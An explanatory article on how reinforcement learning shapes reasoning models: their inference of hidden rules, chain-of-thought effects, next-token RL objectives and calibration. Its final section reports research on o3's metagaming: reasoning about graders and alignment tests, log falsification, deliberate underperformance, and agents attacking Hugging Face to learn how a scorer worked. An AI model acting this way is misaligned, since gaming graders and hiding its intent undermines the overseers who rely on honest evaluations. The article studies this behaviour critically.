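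DeepSeek-V3 and the full R1 are the most closely matched pair, since both come from DeepSeek-V3 Base. But DeepSeek then trained them with different examples and rewards, so they differ by more than one stage of training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test one model on the same games with the same instructions immediately before and after that stage.

GPT-4o judged the answers, including its own, and was probably fair to o3. Three people marked 100 of o3's answers without knowing GPT-4o's decisions, and their majority verdict agreed with GPT-4o's every time. But they did not check GPT-4o's own answers, so we can't tell from this whether GPT-4o marked those too leniently.

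### An early mistake carried forward

Jin and colleagues explain the poor results with a mathematical model in which each step of reasoning moves a belief towards or away from the right answer. If e is the distance between the belief and the answer, then

new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γ × noise.

Here γ is how strongly the model responds to the latest step, and α is how well that step addresses the remaining error. If γ is 0.5 and α is 1, each step halves the old error and adds some noise. If α is 0, the step does not reduce the error. If α is −0.5, the step is misleading and makes the error 25% larger. Ten such steps would multiply the error by about 9, which is how an early mistake could ruin a long chain of thought.

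The paper also claims to prove that expected error is U-shaped in the number of steps, falling at first as the model corrects its initial belief and then rising as noise builds up. The proof fails because it assumes that the total noise grows without limit, but the equation shrinks the noise from earlier steps along with the rest of the old error.

For example, suppose γ is 0.5, α is 1, and the initial squared error and the noise variance are both 1. The expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.344 after one, two and three steps, and keeps falling towards 1/3. When γ and α are constant, the error either always falls or always rises, depending on whether it starts above or below its final level. A U-shaped error curve requires an additional assumption, such as that later steps are noisier than earlier ones.

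The written reasoning gives more direct evidence about what went wrong. Jin and colleagues classified the errors and found that the most common kind was unnecessary arithmetic, as in the distance example, which made up 47% of the errors for the DeepSeek model in chess and 60% in the dice game. Other errors included rules based on too few moves and rules that nothing in the record supported. Only 1–8% of errors arose when the model summed up its reasoning.

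Two annotators agreed on 90 of 100 sampled classifications, but the categories still need some caution. The paper describes the reasoning in one example as correct until the final summary, but there was already a mistake before that. The piece had moved from c3 to f4, while the reasoning moved it from c3 to f3 and then to g4.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where calculation often leads to reward, might encourage a habit of looking for arithmetic. The study does not test this explanation, because it includes no earlier versions of the models that could show whether the habit became more common during reinforcement learning.

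### Better results from the same weights

Changing the instructions greatly improved the reasoning models' performance. Jin and colleagues tried a template for breaking the task into parts, an example of how to think through a game, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the six unusual chess rules.

| Instructions | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-Mini | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
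| Original | 17% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Template | 22% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Example of thinking | 45% | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Token limit | 30% | 17% | 18% | 14% |
| All three | 50% | 41% | 30% | 22% |

With all three, o3 did better than GPT-4o had with the original instructions. o3's weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to find many of the rules it had missed. Its low original score reflects its default approach to the task, much as greedy decoding on parity hid a solution that the model had already learned.

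The example of thinking also gave the models useful hints that no mathematics was needed and that they should consider movement, direction and symmetry. For the chess rules, these hints rule out many wrong hypotheses. GPT-4o did not receive them, so part of the gain may come from better information about the rules instead of better reasoning.

The token limit is a fairer test of whether long reasoning does harm, because it gives the models no information about the rules. It raised the average of all four models, which supports the idea that they often reached a good answer and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning. But comparing only two lengths cannot establish a U-shape.

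The three instructions together also raised o3's score on 20 problems from the 2024 AIME, from 45% to 65%. The starting score is surprisingly low, since the earlier DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9%. The experiment's settings may have lowered it, and they could have lowered o3's scores on the games too.

### Answering directly or writing out the steps

Prompting the same model with and without an instruction to think step by step helps separate the effect of writing out steps from that of reinforcement learning. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction, its average on the unusual chess rules stayed at 41–42%. In GPT-4o, a chain of thought alone neither improved performance nor produced the failures seen in o3.

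*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a much larger scale, with 16 models and nine datasets that included grid puzzles, number lists and translation into artificial languages. Each prompt showed several inputs with their outputs, and the model had to give the output for a new input. Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often than answers after a chain of thought, a relative improvement of 20%. The gap was largest on tasks with symbols, and on two datasets it grew as the number of examples rose from 3 to 15.

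These main results concern only prompting. Zheng and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they could not answer directly. The results therefore show that a chain of thought can worsen inference from examples in a model with fixed weights, but they don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

Part of the harm from chain of thought came from the distance it put between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, their accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text grew longer. When the chain of thought came before the examples, accuracy improved, though it was still lower than with direct answers.

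The models were also better at using a rule than at finding one. On MiniSCAN, which uses an artificial language, they gave the right answer after a chain of thought in 16.7% of cases, but stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3%. So in many cases, a model produced the right output after describing the wrong rule.

Zheng and colleagues attribute such successes to implicit reasoning, in which the network picks up the pattern without putting it into words. In their tests, a correct direct answer with a wrong stated rule was 7.5 times as common as the reverse on number lists and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. The hypothesis a model states can therefore differ from the one that best predicts its answers. The hidden-rule games measured only stated hypotheses, so they may underestimate what the models had learned from the moves.

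A smaller comparison, on three datasets, did include reasoning models and compared their answers with direct answers from chat models. The chat model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%. R1 was about 7 points worse at translating sentences into logical notation and 6.5 points better on RAVEN, a set of visual pattern puzzles converted to numbers and symbols. R1 used about 13 times as many tokens, by a measure that counts each prompt token as a quarter of an output token.

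QwQ-32B and o1-mini did worse on average than all four chat models, but both are small models. Among the models compared, the two that share a base model nearly tied. These results do not support a general claim that reinforcement learning damages inference from examples.

### When the right answer is improbable text

A preference for familiar explanations may come from training on prediction and remain after reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for such a preference in o1-preview, OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model. They had previously found that chat models do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks with a fixed procedure that works equally well for any text.

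One of the tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages correctly but only 47% of the least probable, even though decoding requires only counting and should not depend on what the message means. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, on this task and three others, such as reversing a list of words.

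This pattern would arise if the model combined an unreliable calculation with its expectations about text. Suppose it is unsure whether a decoded letter is a or b, so the word could be "stay" or "stby". Its knowledge of English favours "stay", which is correct if the message is ordinary English but wrong if the message really contains "stby".

o1-preview was less sensitive to how common the task was. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word than from the second, whereas o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. A difference reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. When the messages in a shift cipher were less probable, o1-preview did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12.

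McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the probability of text could affect the model's answer. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and choose the one with the most plausible result. OpenAI hid the chain of thought, so the researchers could not tell which occurred. Reinforcement learning would put little pressure on the model to lose the preference for probable text if most answers in training were ordinary text, because the preference would then help more often than it hurt.

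*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested later reasoning models on ciphers, using messages made of random non-words. QwQ-32B failed to decode them, often because it doubted its result and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but its chain of thought repeatedly questioned the output because it was not English. R1's success appears to rest on a single query, so it is only an illustration. Still, it shows the model weighing a correct calculation against a preference for meaningful text in its reasoning.

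The other study, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), included the Atbash cipher, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on. It is as simple as a shift cipher but less common in training data. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning models handle rare tasks better. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did better than o4-mini.

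A more direct method measures a model's preferences when it has no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. The strings had no hidden message, so every shift was equally plausible.

The researchers recorded the log-probability of each shift relative to a reference shift and fitted one set of preferences to all the prompts. When there is no evidence to account for, the best estimate is close to the average of these values, pulled slightly towards equal preference. Each model favoured some shifts over others, in a pattern that differed between models. This may partly reflect a general tendency to write certain numbers, rather than a belief about ciphers. Applying the method to a base model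 before and after reinforcement learning could show whether training changed the model's starting preferences or only its use of evidence.

### ARC-AGI

The results on hidden rules come from models released by mid-2025, and later models are far better at a related task. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids. It must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The original puzzles were among the nine datasets in *The Curse of CoT*.

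ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that o3 scored 3.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the same test in July 2026, so o3's poor performance on the hidden-rule games cannot reflect a general limit of reasoning models.

These scores do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either. More than a year separated the two models, and OpenAI could have changed the base model, the training data and the amount of computation used for each answer in that time. Practice on similar puzzles could also have taught a model which kinds of rule the designers tend to use, and so improved its starting preferences.

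The puzzles also suit written reasoning better than the chess games do. Each example pair contains a complete output grid, so a model can apply a candidate rule to the input grid and compare the result with the output, cell by cell. A wrong rule will usually fail on at least one pair, and the model can then try another. A model that reasons for longer can test more rules, and reinforcement learning with a checker rewards it when this succeeds.

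In the chess games, checking a rule against the observed moves is less conclusive. If those moves are short enough, they all fit the rule that a piece can move any distance up to 8, because the record does not list the moves that the hidden rule forbids. To reject the broader rule, the model has to detect that the moves form a narrower pattern than that rule would predict. More time for checking does not help unless the model also gives the narrower pattern enough weight.

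## Reinforcement learning with the next word as the answer

Most comparisons between base models and reasoning models change both the source of the text the model learns from and the way training scores it, so they cannot show which change matters.

Two methods from 2025 partly separate these differences by applying reinforcement learning to existing text. In both, the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT) rewards the model for predicting the token correctly, while RLP rewards it when the chain of thought makes the token more probable.

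### Naming the next token

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used RPT to train a model on 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Many tokens are easy to guess, so they used a small model to find the positions where the next token was uncertain and trained only on those.

1. The model reads the text so far and writes eight responses, each with a chain of thought and a prediction.
2. A program gives a response a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token. Otherwise the reward is 0.
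3. GRPO, without a KL penalty, makes the successful responses more likely.

If the text continues with "size and decreases", the predictions "size" and "size and" both earn 1, while "siz" earns 0.

The starting model was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the next token in new solutions, at three levels of difficulty.

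| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| RPT model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

RPT gained three to four points over direct prediction, about as much as moving to a model with 32 billion parameters. The second row shows that the starting model could hardly do the task when it reasoned first. Some of the training must have taught the model what the task required, since rewording the instructions alone could raise the initial score from 3% to 6%.

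On 200 hard questions with checkable answers, the RPT model scored 56.3% and the starting model 51.2%. Ordinary RLVR then added about two points to each score. When Dong and colleagues instead continued training the starting model on the same solutions with the prediction objective, its score fell to 10.7%.

This last comparison is unfair to prediction. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* that training on brief solutions alone disrupts a reasoning model's tendency to reason at length. The low score may reflect the loss of that tendency more than any weakness in the prediction objective.

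Dong and colleagues also report that RPT led the model to consider more hypotheses. They found phrases such as "probably" and "something like" 162% more often in the RPT model's reasoning than in the starting model's. But they compared the RPT model predicting tokens with the starting model solving problems. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of training, because a model guessing how someone else's sentence continues would naturally use "probably" more often.

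### Rewarding a thought for better prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, do not ask the model to name a token. Their method has four steps.

1. The model reads a document up to a randomly chosen token and writes 16 thoughts about what comes next.
2. After each thought, the model gives a probability for the token that actually follows.
3. A second copy of the model, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the model's past weights, gives a probability for the same token without any thought.
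4. As in GRPO, training reinforces the thoughts that beat the group's average.

The reward for a thought is

r = log p(token | text, thought) − log p̄(token | text),

where p̄ is the second copy's probability. A thought that raises the probability of the true token from 30% to 60% earns 1 bit, and one that lowers it to 15% loses 1 bit. Averaged over the tokens that could follow, the reward equals the reduction in log loss that the thought produces.

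The second copy has to lag behind the model by the right amount. If it kept up with the model, the comparison would give almost no reward, and if it never changed, the comparison would become too easy.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general text. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests.

| Training | Before further training | After SFT and RLVR |
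|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Continued prediction on the same tokens | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

The mathematics part of these averages is too low because the paper divides the sum of five scores by six, but correcting this hardly changes the gaps.

RLP uses far more computation per token of text, since the model writes 16 thoughts for each document. In a smaller run on 170 million tokens, RLP averaged 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for prediction on 6 billion tokens, which Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimate to cost as much. (Their appendix gives 35.6% for this baseline, but that figure belongs to a different run.)

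However, the prediction baseline may have been weak because its learning rate was too low for it to learn all it could from its 6 billion tokens. The rate was at most one millionth, which is normal for reinforcement learning. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rates 30 to 300 times as high for training on prediction.

Much of RLP's early advantage also seems to come from the habit of reasoning before answering. A 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained with RLP at first scored 18.5 points higher than the version without it, but only 2.8 points higher after both went through the same SFT and RLVR. By then, the version without RLP did better on science questions with sampled answers, scoring 66.9% against 64.8%. The effect of RLP also depended heavily on the length of the thoughts. It lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 34.0% to 11.5% when thoughts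 were limited to 64 tokens, but raised it to 42.2% when the limit was 2,048.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the smaller model with RPT. After one pass through the same documents, the model scored 43.4% with RLP and 41.7% with RPT, although RPT gave rewards on many more tokens. On another dataset, where they made the number of rewarded tokens equal, it scored 42.9% with RLP and 35.7% with RPT.

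One likely reason is that RLP's reward gives more information. When none of a base model's sampled responses predicts the correct token, RPT has nothing to reinforce, but RLP can still rank the thoughts by how much each one helped predict it. The two rewards also treat uncertainty differently, and scores on mathematics and science tests do not measure this difference.

### Proper scoring rules

In the earlier example, "2, 4, 8" continues with 16 in 60% of texts, 14 in 30% and something else in 10%. Suppose the text before the sequence gives no clue about which continuation will follow, and the second copy in RLP already assigns probabilities that match these frequencies.

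| Probabilities given to 16, 14 and other | Average reward for matching | Average log-likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.46 | 0 bits |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.53 | −0.15 bits |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.59 | −1.38 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.60 | minus infinity |

A *proper scoring rule* scores probabilities so that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true ones. Log loss is one. RLP's reward is another, because it only subtracts a baseline that the thought cannot change. A matching reward is not a proper scoring rule, since it is highest when all the probability goes to 16.

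Reinforcement learning therefore need not destroy calibration. RPT and RLP both train a model on its own samples, but only RPT's reward favours giving all the probability to the most common continuation. Dong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for a wrong token to which the model had given high probability. The results were similar, and this variant would still favour always answering 16.

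RLP also scores each thought separately. Suppose the model argues for 16 in 60% of its thoughts, for 14 in 30% and for something else in 10%, and after each thought it assigns 98% probability to the answer it argued for and 1% to each alternative. Averaged over many samples, its predictions would match the frequencies almost exactly, but its average log loss would be 3.6 bits instead of 1.3. RLP therefore gives a higher average reward to thoughts that keep both 16 and 14 open than to thoughts that each commit to one.

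An example thought from Hatamizadeh and colleagues fits this description. A news report about a school competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will". The thought lists possible continuations, which are what the classes receive, how the ornaments they made will be displayed, or some other rule, without settling on one.

There is less evidence on whether the trained models are calibrated. Training with a proper scoring rule should lower log loss, and RLP did lower the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.83 to 4.48. But the RLP paper credits the thoughts for this gain, so it apparently compares a model that reasons first with one that does not. Dong and colleagues report only accuracy for RPT, which would not change if the model became overconfident in its best guess.

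### Prediction as a one-step policy gradient

Wu and colleagues show that ordinary prediction can itself be written as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is a single token. The model draws a token a, to which it gives probability π(a), and receives

r(a) = 1/π(a) if a is the next token in the text, and 0 otherwise.

Raising the log probability of the right token changes the weights in the same direction as raising its probability, but divides the size of the change by that probability. A plain matching reward lacks this division.

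In the number example, a calibrated model's reward is 1.67 for matching 16, 3.33 for matching 14 and 10 for matching the third outcome. These answers match 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so each has an average reward of 1 and training favours none of them. With a plain reward of 1 for any match, the averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so training moves probability towards 16. If the model doesn't reason first, dividing the reward by the answer's probability is the only difference between training it to match the frequencies and training it to always give its best guess.

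In practice, training on prediction does not need to draw tokens, because the text supplies the right one. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in 1,000 would otherwise need about 1,000 draws to find it.

Wu and colleagues then altered the reward to see how the shape of a base model's predictions affects later reinforcement learning. They raised 1/π(a) to the power (1 − π(a))^β. Setting β to 0 gives log loss, while negative values make the predictions more confident and positive values make them more varied. With β = −0.25, the average rewards in the number example become about 1.14 for 16, 1.12 for 14 and 1.06 for the third outcome, so the model shifts towards 16 and the objective is no longer a proper scoring rule.

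The models were trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion that contained more reasoning, and finally with GRPO on mathematics problems. At 4 and 10 billion parameters, the version with more confident predictions did better than the version with more varied ones on average accuracy, majority vote and pass@64, although more varied predictions might be expected to help a model explore and so gain more from reinforcement learning. The varied version quickly lost its variety once reinforcement learning began, and its responses became much shorter.

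A plausible reason is that unlikely tokens do more harm in long solutions. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 500-token solution succeeds only 0.7% of the time. Penalising tokens outside the model's 100 most probable also gave good results, which fits this explanation. A calibrated model is optimal for prediction, but it may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

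### Confidence after right-or-wrong rewards

A model can also express uncertainty by stating how confident it is in an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained it on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then asked the model to state its confidence in each answer, and also tested it on six datasets of other kinds.

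Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. Damani and colleagues propose a method called RLCR.

| Model | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
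| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward probably made the model more confident everywhere. Its calibration error rose on other tasks, and probably fell on the trained task only because more of its answers were right. After training, the error equals the share of wrong answers, 37% on the trained task and 46% elsewhere, which is what we would see if the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 100%. The base model's figures imply a lower average confidence, about 93%.

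The base model's error is large even though log loss favours calibration. Log loss applies to token probabilities, and a model can have accurate token probabilities without being able to state its confidence in its own answer as an accurate percentage. These results are therefore evidence about stated confidence, and only indirectly about next-token probabilities.

RLCR asks for an answer and a confidence q, and rewards them with

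1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The squared term is the *Brier score*, another proper scoring rule. Suppose 16 is right 60% of the time and 14 is right 30% of the time. Answering 16 with 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.36, answering 16 with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and answering 14 with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The best policy is to give the most probable answer and state its true chance of being right.

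Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score here. Answering 16 with 60% confidence would, on average, earn 0.60 for correctness and lose 0.67 for the log loss (in nats), for a total of −0.07. The model could do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule avoids this problem if its penalties are suitably bounded. RLP can use log-likelihood safely because it always scores the token in the text, so the model cannot switch to something easier to be certain about.

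RLCR restores only part of the information a calibrated predictor provides. A model trained with it would answer "16, with 60% confidence", which leaves out that 14 is three times as likely as all the remaining possibilities together. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines correctness with the Brier score, but uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final prediction.

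### Prediction on the same text

Other researchers have extended the idea of reasoning before prediction. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts RPT to models that repeat internal computations instead of writing out their reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first uses SFT on text with thoughts added by a teacher model, then uses reinforcement learning to make the thoughts more useful for predicting the next passage.

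Tang and colleagues asked whether learning from such text requires reinforcement learning. They trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base using 421,000 brief mathematics solutions and 152,000 long chains of thought from a DeepSeek model. One version learned from the long chains of thought through SFT and then from the brief solutions through RPT. Another learned from both in a single stage of SFT, which they call Mixed SFT. They then trained every version with the same RLVR and averaged each version's scores on six sets of competition problems.

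| Training before RLVR | Score after RLVR |
|---|---|
| SFT on long reasoning only | 59.0% |
| SFT on brief solutions, then on long reasoning | 51.7% |
| SFT on long reasoning, then RPT | 64.2% |
| Mixed SFT | 67.4% |

RPT improved the model's scores after RLVR, but Mixed SFT improved them more and used less than a sixtieth of the computing time. Before RLVR, Mixed SFT had by far the lowest scores because the model had learned two conflicting styles of answer. RLVR corrected the style, much as it brought out the step-by-step solution to parity that the model had learned but didn't produce under greedy decoding.

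The order of training mattered as much as the objective, since SFT on the same data in two stages did worse than SFT without the brief solutions. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the second stage erasing part of what the model learned in the first.

RPT raised the model's accuracy after reasoning from 29% to 55% on a sample of supposedly difficult tokens, but the model could already predict 48% of them without reasoning. Its thoughts became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the immediate phrase. Changing the training to keep the thoughts long and varied did not improve the final scores. Adding RPT after Mixed SFT did not improve them either, so the advantage of SFT does not come only from covering more text with the same compute.

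These results come from one base model and mostly from mathematics. Tang and colleagues did not test RLP, and no independent replication of it seems to have appeared. RLP's reward should at least avoid one weakness they found in RPT, which gives full reward for naming a token the model would have predicted without reasoning. Under RLP, a thought about such a token receives almost no reward.

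## OpenAI's o3: reasoning about how answers are graded

Under reinforcement learning, a model's reward depends on a grader as well as on the task. If the task is clear and the grader is accurate, the model earns the most reward by doing the task, but if the task is ambiguous or the grader makes mistakes, it can earn more by working out what the grader will accept.

Suppose thousands of training problems ask for the number after 2, 4, 8. The checker accepts only 16 in 60% of them and only 14 in the rest, and the two kinds of problem differ slightly in layout. A model that always answers 16 earns an average reward of 0.60. A model that uses the layout to predict which answer the checker will accept can earn 1.00 without being any better at continuing sequences.

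OpenAI's o3, which did badly on the hidden-rule games, wrote more and more about how its answers would be graded as its training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe this change in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's research blog. They borrow the word *metagaming* from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task as described. For example, a model that has to fill in a log might reason about whether a program will search its entries for certain words.

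Metagaming is broader than suspecting a test. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming, even if it believes the situation is real. A model might also correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions.

### More reasoning about tests and graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one part of o3's capabilities training. This stage used reinforcement learning to improve the model's problem solving and came before any safety training.

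The alignment tests gave the model an opportunity or a motive to deceive, cheat or hold back. The share of responses in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. On tests of engineering ability the share stayed at zero, so the model had not simply learned to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test, according to an automated monitor that read the chains of thought.

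During training, the model did not become significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training changed how readily the model thought about tests, not how well it could recognise them.

In one alignment test, the model must complete a private survey about upgrades for a later deployment and then give a copy to a safety board. The board will refuse the upgrades if the model seeks too much power in its answers. During training, the model came to consider a wider range of hypotheses about what would earn reward on this test. In one response from late in training, it wrote that it had to decide "what to answer to board to maximize final reward".

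A model that writes more will mention graders more often by chance, so the researchers also checked the length of the reasoning. In the Log Falsification test, the model records values that exceed a permitted limit and has a motive to falsify them. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so length cannot explain the rise, although the model might have become more speculative in general.

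The model apparently thought more about being evaluated when doing so could affect its answer. Researchers trained it on two versions of a question-and-answer test. In one, scoring above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment, and several measures of evaluation awareness rose during training. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which gave the model no reason to underperform, and the measures did not rise. Researchers told the model in both versions that it was being evaluated, so the difference cannot come from recognising an evaluation.

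The model also began to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and these words more often referred to something outside the task. These terms were hard to find without extensive reading, so a monitor that looked only for words like "grader" would have missed some of the reasoning.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased during training runs more recent than o3's. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

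### Misaligned actions and reward hacking

Metagaming increased, but behaviour did not change as clearly. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down but ended close to where it started. In many of the alignment tests, however, the rate rose or stayed high.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task as intended. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across all of o3's training tasks during this period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the openly malicious persona that other researchers had produced by training models on bad behaviour.

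It is not obvious why training made thinking about the grader more common if it so rarely led to a successful hack. It may have helped in legitimate ways, since a model that reasons about what hidden tests might cover is likely to write code that handles more cases. Or it may have contributed nothing and spread only because it tended to appear in successful responses. OpenAI has not published enough about o3's training to settle this.

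The effects of later safety training varied widely between tests. The table compares the last checkpoint of this capabilities training with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Questions with a motive to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
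| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The model may have improved on Log Falsification because it learned to be honest for the right reasons, or because it still reasons about graders without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on ways to distinguish the two explanations.

In ordinary use, people who checked flagged transcripts confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of model turns sampled from ChatGPT. These two rates can't be compared with each other because the samples came from different models, but both are far lower than the rates on alignment tests.

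### How a pattern of thought spreads

The *behavioural selection model* is a simple account of why reasoning about graders might become more common. It treats a language model as a collection of patterns of thought, each with some influence on its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Reward made the step-by-step solution to parity more common in the same way, but the behavioural selection model covers motives as well as methods.

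On programming problems, a model could try to write code that does what the user wants, try to write whatever the grader will accept, or rely on a set of habits that each suit one type of problem. If the grader is accurate, all three patterns can earn full reward, so training doesn't favour one over the others.

Now suppose 5% of the problems have faulty tests that reject correct code, and a model focused on the grader can always pass those tests. That model passes every time, while a model focused on the user passes 95% of the time. Sixty rounds of filtering for passing responses would multiply the odds of the grader-focused pattern by about 22.

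But training can only reinforce what the model tries. If it never tries to satisfy a faulty test, problems with such tests won't reinforce the grader-focused pattern. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly argues that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first.

Proponents of the behavioural selection model accept that it leaves a lot out. An AI model might reflect on its aims and change them, or ideas might spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. What a model learns early can also determine what it tries later. The basic version also omits the fact that developers test a model before release and may retrain it if they dislike what they find.

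### A toy model of reasoning about reward

The essay *Physics of RL* turns this account into a small mathematical model. Let p be the chance that a response reasons about reward. The expected reward is then

p × (average reward when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) × (average reward otherwise).

If the pattern appears in a fraction p = 1% of responses, and the average reward is 0.8 with the pattern and 0.5 without it, the expected reward is 0.503. Small gradient steps raise the pattern's log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference between the averages. This product is 0.003 at p = 1% and 0.075 at p = 50%, so the log-odds rise about 25 times as fast once half the responses contain the pattern.

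Meanwhile, the model gets better at the tasks without thinking about reward. The essay calls this "local skill" because it consists of methods that suit a particular task. If local skill becomes as effective as the pattern while the pattern is still rare, the pattern loses its advantage and stays rare. The pattern can also become common without an initial advantage if the model's skill at using it improves fast enough.

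Training on varied tasks can favour reasoning about the grader over task-specific skills. Thinking about what a grader will reward could help on almost any task, whereas a trick for one kind of puzzle may be useless on another. If the habit transfers between tasks and the skills don't, every task reinforces the habit, while the model has to learn each skill separately.

The table shows a simplified case in which the habit transfers completely and local skill does not transfer. Training on one task alone would raise the share of responses that show the habit from 1% to 1.2% before local skill caught up.

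| Number of tasks | Final share, starting at 1% | Final share, starting at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 89% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 99% | 96% |

The jump between four and six tasks occurs because the habit spreads faster as it becomes more common. Halving its starting frequency almost doubles the number of tasks needed for it to take over. The simulations in *Physics of RL* similarly need more tasks as the starting frequency falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

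The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every response either reasons about reward or does not, with nothing in between.
- The model can eventually earn full reward either way.
- Getting better at one way of working does not help with the other.
- The effects of different tasks on each other simply add up.
- The model trains on all the tasks at once.

*Physics of RL* describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic. In practice, a model that learns to program better should do better whether or not it thinks about graders. The essay suggests that if local skill also improved the reward-focused responses, the habit of thinking about reward would take over more easily. But some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely, which would reduce the advantage of thinking about reward. The toy model also ignores how much longer the extra reasoning makes a response, which could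 matter if training penalises length.

The rise in o3's metagaming fits the model but does not test it. A test would need training runs that differ only in how varied their tasks are. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments of this kind on models whose skills and habits researchers can control.

### Copies with opposite beliefs

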